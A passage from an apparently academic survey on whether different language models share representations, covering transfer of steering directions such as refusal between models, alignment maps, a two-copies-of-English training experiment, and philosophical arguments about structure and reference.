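This map is the same, apart from its overall scale, as a ridge map fitted to the same anchors with a very large penalty. The penalty makes the map stable with only 300 pairs, but the map can then transfer a direction only to the extent that the anchors vary along it in both models.

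Increasing α from −5 to +5 with the transferred direction raised Mistral's refusal rate on harmful requests by 22 percentage points for prompts like those used to build the direction, and by 43 and 46 points on two other benchmarks. Random directions had little effect. In some settings, the transferred direction produced more refusals than Mistral's own. On arithmetic, steering changed the style of the answers without making them more accurate. Neither the transferred direction nor Mistral's own had a consistent effect on social bias.

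Kim and Han say that the receiving model needs no labelled examples, but they chose each model's layer by how closely its behavioural directions matched those of the other families, and computing those directions requires labels. Choosing layers this way also inflates the reported similarity between families, which has an average cosine of 0.79 when Gemma is excluded. The inflation may be small, since similarity was stable across a broad range of middle layers.

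Gemma was an exception, averaging a cosine of only 0.19 with the other four models. When it was the receiving model, a classifier named the behaviour correctly 16% of the time, compared with about 83% for the others and 10% by chance. This doesn't show that Gemma represents behaviours differently, because *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* found that probes transferred well to and from a Gemma model, using thousands of pairs and a penalty tuned on separate data. If a few very large coordinates dominate Gemma's activations, they would also dominate its cosines with the anchors and hide the rest of the structure.

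#### Text length and reasoning directions

Text length can distort measurements of how a model reasons. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) measured how directly a model's internal state moves from start to finish as it works through a problem. With length corrected for, harder problems produced more direct paths in programming, mathematics and logic. Without the correction, the paths seemed less direct because the answers were longer. A direction built from examples of a reasoning behaviour could similarly track text length, so researchers should match the examples for length before testing transfer.

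### Aligning only what affects behaviour

Most alignment maps try to match everything in an activation, including information that the model never uses. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, matches only the part that changes behaviour. The method learns an orthogonal matrix for each model, Q_A and Q_B, which rotates its states so that the relevant information sits in the first k coordinates. Let D be a matrix that keeps those coordinates and sets the rest to zero. The tester then replaces B's state with

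h_new = Q_B⁻¹[(I − D)Q_B h_B + D Q_A h_A].

This takes the first k coordinates from A and leaves everything else in B as it was. (Grant also allows each model a scale factor.)

Grant mostly used small networks trained on counting tasks, in which a network reads some number of objects and then must produce the same number of responses. Suppose A has read five objects and B has read two. If the shared coordinates hold the count, B should produce five responses after the swap. Training adjusts the matrices until swaps have the expected effect, and the score is B's accuracy on swaps held out from training.

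Grant's method is stricter than ordinary stitching. It requires swaps to work from model A to model B, from B to A and within each model, so the chosen coordinates have to affect behaviour in both. A stitch works in only one direction and can use information in A that has no effect on A's own behaviour. Grant's method also needs only one matrix per model, while stitching needs a separate map for every ordered pair. In one case study, Grant found that recurrent networks can encode numbers differently depending on their task.

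Like stitching with a task loss, the method is trained on behaviour, so it could still find unusual states that happen to produce the right output. The tester also has to know what the right behaviour would be after each swap, which is easy for counting but hard for open-ended text. Grant's largest test used versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model fine-tuned to be toxic or non-toxic. These share a base model, so the method has not yet been shown to work on large, independently trained language models.

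### What separates the successes from the failures

The clearest difference is how much the transferred vector has to specify. A refusal direction only has to push the model towards one of two behaviours, and the model's own state supplies everything else, whereas a state that represents "What is the square of 9?" has to specify both the operation and the number. Cárdenas Piepereit replaced the target's whole state at one position, so any error in the map also removed information the target needed.

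The number of pairs probably matters too. Murphy and Brostow fitted their rotations on 6,000 words, more than the 5,120 dimensions of a typical 13-billion-parameter model. Armstrong and colleagues fitted their maps on about 570 questions, though the teachers had thousands of dimensions, so the maps could easily overfit. Kim and Han succeeded with only 300 anchors, but their method acts like a very large regularization penalty and they transferred only a few broad behaviours.

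The studies used different scores to test rotations, so their seemingly opposed results don't directly conflict. Murphy and Brostow scored the effect of each direction. Armstrong and colleagues measured R² and got an average of −0.557 with a rotation on TruthfulQA, worse than ridge maps fitted on shuffled pairs. They concluded that the models' spaces are not related by rotation. But a rotation can't shrink its predictions when the match is weak, so it can preserve some useful directions and still have a very poor R². If the two sets of vectors have the same mean and equal variance, the rotation's R² is 2c − 1, where c is the correlation between the mapped and true vectors. R² is then negative whenever c is below 0.5, and −0.557 corresponds to a c of about 0.22.

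The failures are also less informative than the successes. Murphy and Brostow, Kim and Han, and *VERS* all compare the transferred vector with one built in the receiving model. Neither Armstrong and colleagues nor Cárdenas Piepereit makes this comparison, so a low success rate in their experiments could come from the map or from how they inject the state.

No one has yet varied these factors one at a time. A direct test would use one map between two independently trained models to transfer a refusal direction, a set of word directions and the full internal state for a question. Testers would compare each transfer with the target model's own direction or state and with a transfer through a shuffled map, then repeat the test on more pairs of models. If the directions transferred but the full state did not, even though the target model's own state worked, this would be good evidence that the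 models share some directions but not the whole space.

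## Whether successful transfer shows shared meaning

Even if a whole internal state could be transferred from one model to another without loss, it might not mean the same thing in both. Someone who says two models share a representation space may be making any of four claims, and good evidence for one can be poor evidence for the others.

| Claim | Test that bears on it | Rival explanation that remains |
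|---|---|---|
| Both models contain the same information in decodable form | Transfer a probe through a map fitted on neutral text | The task is coarse, or the map does most of the work |
| The same relations hold among the items | Compare distances or neighbours, or match the spaces without pairs | Both models learned the same word statistics |
| Matching states play the same role in computation | Write one model's state into the other and look for a specific effect | The models agree only near the output |
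| Matching states refer to the same things | Check what in the world each state depends on, and what it is used for | Different things can fit the same pattern of relations and roles |

The first claim can be true merely because the task is coarse. In the earlier film-review example, a sentiment probe would transfer even if one model relied on words of praise and the other on the star rating in the text.

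Two models can share relations between words just because those words occur together in text. "Doctor" and "hospital" often appear in the same documents, so models trained on similar text will probably place them close together, whatever else they represent about doctors. Cárdenas Piepereit tested for this with 12 pairs of associated words and 12 pairs of near-synonyms, none of which looked alike. In Qwen2 and Mistral, the associated words were closer than chance at all five layers tested. The synonyms were closer than chance at every layer only in Mistral, and in the other three models the result at the middle layers was not significant. We would expect this if most of these models grouped words by how often they occur together. But 12 pairs are too few to rule out a modest effect, and a word on its own may not provide enough context to determine its sense.

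It's also risky to infer that representations play the same role in two models because they have the same relations to one another. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues show that researchers who compare tables of similarities can draw wrong conclusions about mechanism, which could explain some contradictory findings about whether artificial networks process images as primates do. Writing states into a model is a better test, but what it shows depends on the layer. The late-layer compatibility between Qwen and Llama, for instance, shows only that a map can convert one model's finished prediction into the other's format.

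### Two copies of English

A recent experiment separates shared relations from a shared role more cleanly than most. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained each language model on two copies of English. In copy 1, each token has a number from 0 to 65,535. Copy 2 splits text into tokens the same way but adds 65,536 to every number, so "dog" has a different token in each copy. The copies have the same grammar, word frequencies and meanings, but no tokens in common.

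To find out whether facts learned in one copy were available in the other, they added 2,048 invented facts to the training text, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. Each fact appeared about 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each copy, in varying words. After training, they tested the model with multiple-choice questions in both copies and fitted

accuracy in copy 1 = α + β₁N₁ + β₂N₂,

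where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of times the fact appeared in each copy. The transfer score is 100 × β₂/β₁, averaged with the same ratio for questions in copy 2. A score of 100% means that reading a fact in the other copy helps as much as reading it in the same copy, and 0% means that it doesn't help at all.

The score was −2.6% for a model with 360 million parameters and −1.5% for one with 7 billion. When the documents in both copies were the same apart from the invented facts, the score was −0.1%. Sampling noise is several percentage points, so all three results are consistent with no transfer.

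But the two copies had a common geometry. Gaber and colleagues compared the vectors that the smaller model had learned for about 36,000 pairs of corresponding tokens. On scores calibrated so that chance is 0, CKA was 0.68 and mutual k-NN was 0.65. Corresponding vectors pointed in unrelated directions, with an average cosine of 0.01, but a linear map fitted on 80% of the tokens raised the cosine to 0.56 for the remaining 20%. By CKA and mutual k-NN, the two copies were about as similar as the vocabularies of two separately trained models.

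A tester who compared the two halves would therefore correctly report shared relations. But the network had no map between them, and learning a fact in one copy did not help it answer questions in the other.

Several changes to training restored transfer in the smaller model.

| Change | Transfer score |
|---|---|
| None | −2.6% |
| Use one set of tokens for both copies, but scramble which word each token stands for in copy 2 | −2.6% |
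| Force corresponding tokens to share 20% of their coordinates | 8.6% |
| Force them to share 50% | 82.7% |
| Force them to share 99% | 99.1% |
| Share the most frequent 2% of tokens outright | 59.9% |
| Mix words from both copies within 60% of documents | 71.8% |
| Start corresponding tokens from the same vector | 78.6% |

The scrambled version shows that sharing a set of tokens isn't enough, because each shared token has to mean the same thing in both copies. Sharing 2% of tokens worked so well because those tokens make up half of all running text.

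The same approach helped less with real languages. Replacing Arabic words with English dictionary equivalents raised the English-Arabic score from 0.9% to 12.6%, while a scrambled dictionary gave 3.0%. For Russian, the dictionary raised the score from 1.9% to 23.3%.

The intermediate scores are unreliable because Gaber and colleagues ran each condition only once and their formula assumes that every exposure adds the same amount of accuracy, when accuracy actually rises quickly at first and then levels off. They also tried a curved formula, which fitted the data better but lowered the score for starting from the same vectors from 78.6% to 45.1% and the score for the Arabic dictionary from 12.6% to 0.49%. A score of 0.49% means that reading a fact 1,000 times in one language is worth reading it about five times in the other. They prefer the straight line because the parameters of the curved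 formula are hard to separate. The main contrast appears with both formulas, with almost no transfer between separate copies and 88% to 99% when corresponding tokens share nearly all their coordinates.

Without a map between the two copies, the network didn't use corresponding tokens interchangeably, even though they had the same meaning to any reader and similar relations to other tokens. The experiment doesn't show that a map fitted after training would fail to connect two models. Here, subtracting 65,536 from each token number is a perfect map, since it turns a question in copy 2 into one in copy 1, which the model could then answer from what it had learned there.

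### Can similar relations give states the same content?

The idea that relations matter more than individual representations goes back at least to the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman. In 1970 they proposed that the mind represents objects by a second-order isomorphism, in which the relations among representations match the relations among the objects. A mental representation of a square doesn't have to be square, but it should be more like the representation of a rectangle than like that of a flash of green light. Tversky (1979) reports their finding that people judged the similarity of US states' shapes much the same way from the names alone as from the outlines.

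CKA and mutual k-NN also compare relations, but they compare one model's representations with another's and leave out the objects. Two models could therefore match closely while misrepresenting the world in the same way.

The philosopher Paul Churchland applied a similar idea to neural networks. On his view, a concept's meaning depends on its position in a space of possible activations, and concepts with similar positions have similar meanings. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that we can compare positions in two people's spaces only if the spaces have the same dimensions. To decide that, we need to know whether a dimension in one space means the same as a dimension in the other, which is the question the theory was meant to answer.

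Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied that two networks can be compared without matching their dimensions, by measuring the distances between all pairs of points in each network and correlating the two lists. They tested this on small networks trained to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Correlations were above 0.87 between networks that received the samples in the same format but started from different random weights. They were still above 0.8 between networks that received the light measurements in three different numerical formats. In a second experiment, networks with 3 to 10 hidden units had an average correlation of 0.93 with one another, but only 0.23 with the distances between the raw inputs.

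These results answer the technical part of the objection, because they show that networks of different sizes can be compared. They are weaker evidence that the networks share content. Every network had to separate the same five colours, and shared clusters alone can produce a high correlation, as they can with CKA, even if the networks arranged the shades of red quite differently. Agreement was also much lower, about 0.3, when the second experiment compared networks trained on light measurements with networks given only each sample's serial number. Laakso and Cottrell attribute the lower agreement to shorter training.

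Churchland called their method a decisive answer. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, disagreed because they thought he had confused two kinds of space. In a semantic space, each dimension stands for a property, such as weight. In a neural space, each dimension is the activity of one neuron. Finding similar patterns of activity in brains of different sizes doesn't establish that those patterns have similar content, and they argue that Churchland gives no reason to think it does.

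They also give an example relevant to claims about a shared subspace. Suppose my concept of a rock has a position on three dimensions: hard to soft, black to white, and heavy to light. Yours has the same position on all three, but you also have a dimension for how alive things are, and you think rocks are more alive than turtles. Our concepts match on the shared dimensions, yet it's doubtful that we have the same concept. The example is less effective against Laakso and Cottrell's measure, which uses distances in the whole space. Your extra dimension would change the distance between rocks and turtles, so a test that included both could detect the difference.

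Fodor and Lepore also point out that any two things are similar in some respect, and that a small difference can matter a great deal. A landscape with a hungry tiger in it can look almost the same as one without. Similarly, a map can preserve almost all the variance in a model's states but lose the one direction that a safety probe reads.

### Same structure, different referents

The mathematician Max Newman raised a more general objection. Bertrand Russell had argued that we can know only the structure of the physical world, meaning the pattern of relations among things and not what the things are like in themselves. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, replied that this would leave us knowing almost nothing about the world. Suppose we know only that three things exist and that some relation puts one of them between the other two. This is true of any three things,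 such as a spoon, the Moon and Rome, because we can define a relation by listing which things stand in it. We would therefore know only that there are at least three things.

Some philosophers doubt that the objection is so damaging. *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* distinguishes a reading on which structural knowledge amounts to a count of objects from one on which we know how the relations among the objects are structured but not which objects they are. Knowledge of the second kind is far from trivial. Votsis (2003), in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, also argues that Newman failed to show that structural knowledge is uninformative.

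Comparisons between models can still fail despite the objection, because the tester decides in advance which inputs correspond and which relation to compare, namely a distance between activations. The objection is a problem for the further conclusion that the shared structure is the structure of reality. If any relation in the world may count as a match, some relation will always match. That conclusion is testable only if someone names the relation beforehand, for example by predicting that distances between a model's vectors for cities will follow the distances on a map.

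#### Exchanging hot and cold

Even a perfect match between two models can pair states that refer to opposite things. Suppose people in two worlds write in English and have only two words for temperature, "hot" and "cold". In World 1, fires are hot and ice is cold, while in World 2 the reverse is true. People in both worlds describe temperatures accurately and otherwise write the same things, so the texts from World 2 are the texts from World 1 with "hot" and "cold" swapped.

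We can build simple word vectors by counting how often each word appears near "fire" and near "ice".

| Word | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| hot | (9, 1) | (1, 9) |
| cold | (1, 9) | (9, 1) |
| soup | (7, 2) | (7, 2) |

Both worlds have the same three points. The distances between them are 2.2, 9.2 and 11.3, and since these are all different, only one matching preserves them. It pairs "soup" with "soup" and World 1's "hot" with World 2's "cold". The geometric fit is perfect, even though "hot" and "cold" refer to opposite temperatures.

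The same thing can happen in a full language model. Suppose we train one model on each world's texts, in the same order and from the same starting weights, but swap the initial vectors for "hot" and "cold" in the second model. The trained models would be identical apart from that swap. World 1's model would have the same internal states when processing "The soup is hot" as World 2's model has when processing "The soup is cold". Every transfer test in the earlier sections would succeed, including replacing one model's whole state with the other's. But a probe that detects descriptions of hot things in World 1 would detect descriptions of cold things in World 2.

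Suppose instead that fires are hot in both worlds, and people in World 2 use "cold" as their word for hot things. The texts and the models would be the same as before, but the matching would now be the correct translation. Since the models are the same in both cases, nothing inside them can determine which words refer to the same thing.

Stevan Harnad described a similar difficulty in 1990, which he called the symbol grounding problem. A system of symbols can be perfectly consistent internally without its symbols being connected to anything outside it. Susan Hurley distinguishes a representation's vehicle, the physical or computational state that carries it, from its content, which is what it represents. In the first version of the example, the models have matching vehicles with different contents. Cárdenas Piepereit uses this distinction to explain why the injection experiment, which produced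 related but usually wrong answers, is evidence only that a vehicle transferred.

### Replies to the objection

#### Rich structure

Real data have so much structure that very few matchings fit, which is one good reply to the worry that the match between two models might be arbitrary. A square can be matched to itself in eight ways, but the vectors for thousands of words almost never have such symmetries.

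Uniqueness doesn't solve the problem of reference, because the matching between the two worlds is also unique. But the example is unrealistic, because most language models learn from text written by people who live in the same world and largely use words in the same way. If two such models match in fine detail, their matching states probably derive from words for the same things. This is a good reason for confidence, but it depends on what we know about the training data as well as on the geometry.

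#### Causal role and use

Another reply is that a state's content depends on its causes and its use, which a table of distances leaves out. Causes alone leave the content ambiguous, as Landau and Keren discuss in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. Suppose dogs usually trigger some state, but a horse also triggers it in poor light. The state might represent dogs and sometimes be wrong, or it might correctly represent "dog, or horse in poor light". Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Both descriptions fit the same correlations, so we couldn't tell which is right from a perfect match with another model's state.

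Teleosemantic theories, associated especially with Ruth Millikan, try to explain misrepresentation using the idea of a function. A state represents dogs if its function is to help the system respond to dogs, so it misrepresents when a horse triggers it. In classical versions of the theory, the function comes from evolution, which makes the theory hard to apply to artificial systems. Donald Davidson's Swampman example raises a similar problem. In it, lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally creates an exact copy of a person. The copy has the same internal organisation as the original but no evolutionary history, so on the classical theory his thoughts have no content.

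Nicholas Shea's version is easier to apply to neural networks. He accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first, but argues that they can acquire it as Swampman interacts with the world and learns from success and failure. On his account, learning and design can also supply functions. Shea emphasises how later parts of a system use a state, too. Landau and Keren conclude that researchers should study which components use a representation and how it contributes to success on a task. They think the alignment evidence so far supports only the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

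They also suggest that Gröger and colleagues' retest of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis makes the disjunction problem matter in practice. The connection is loose, because the retest measured how much similarity arises by chance, and the disjunction problem would remain even if two models matched perfectly.

It's unclear how far a theory based on use helps with a model trained only on text. Training rewards the model for predicting words, so the function of its "hot" state may be to track the word rather than the temperature. In the example of the two worlds, the matching states are equally useful for predicting text. Their uses differ only if the models do something outside the text, such as controlling a heater.

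#### Convergence across modalities

Word statistics can't so easily explain a match between a language model and a vision model, because a camera records light from objects rather than sentences about them. Suppose each world also has a model trained on pictures from a heat-sensitive camera. If World 2's fires are cold, they will look dark in these pictures, and the word "cold" will correspond to dark objects. If people there have only swapped the words "hot" and "cold", fires will look bright, and "cold" will correspond to bright objects. Comparing the language model with the vision model can therefore distinguish these two cases, which text alone can't do.

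In the existing experiments, people usually wrote the captions or chose the labels, so language can still influence which images count as similar. The matches found so far are also mostly coarse. Using camera images doesn't solve the disjunction problem either, since a state that responds to pictures of fire might represent fire or just a patch of flickering orange.

Gaber and colleagues argue that their result challenges the assumption that models trained on several kinds of input will naturally generalise across them. If knowledge doesn't pass between two identical copies of English, it may not pass between pictures and text either. They didn't test this, and the Platonic Representation Hypothesis predicts only that the representations will have similar structure. But their result is a reason not to assume that a model with similar image and text representations can apply what it learns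 from images to text, or the reverse.

### What would raise confidence in each claim

The best evidence for shared information would be a map that transfers concepts chosen only after it was fitted. The tester could fit the map on neutral text, freeze it, and then have someone else pick a hundred concepts, including fine distinctions such as whether a text describes a threat or a joke about one. If most of them transferred, it would be hard to attribute the success to a coarse task or to the map itself.

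A test for shared relations should use models whose training text overlaps as little as possible. An unpaired match between a model of Finnish news and a model of Chinese fiction would be more convincing than one between two models of the English web. The tester could also repeat the synonym test with hundreds of pairs in full sentences, and check whether the models match on meaning even when simple counts of neighbouring words don't.

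The invented facts allow a strong test for a shared role. The tester would teach model A about Cultramive, take A's middle-layer state just after it reads the name, and map that state into model B, which has never encountered the company. The tester would then ask B several questions, such as what the company sells and what metal it uses. If B answered correctly, its later layers would have to be using the mapped state much as A's do, because B's own weights can't supply the answers and one finished prediction can't answer several different questions. A state taken from A before it learned the facts would serve as a control, and training B directly on the facts would show the highest accuracy to expect.

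The models need some contact with the world to share reference. The tester could connect both to thermometers and heaters, train them separately to keep a room comfortable, and check whether their matching states respond to the same temperatures and lead to the same actions. The tester could also separate things that usually occur together, for example by showing the models a cold lamp that looks like a fire. If both models first treat the lamp as hot and then correct the mistake after feedback from the thermometer, that would be evidence that their states represent heat rather than the appearance of fire. Shea holds that this kind of learning can determine content, but someone who thinks content requires an evolutionary history would not be persuaded.
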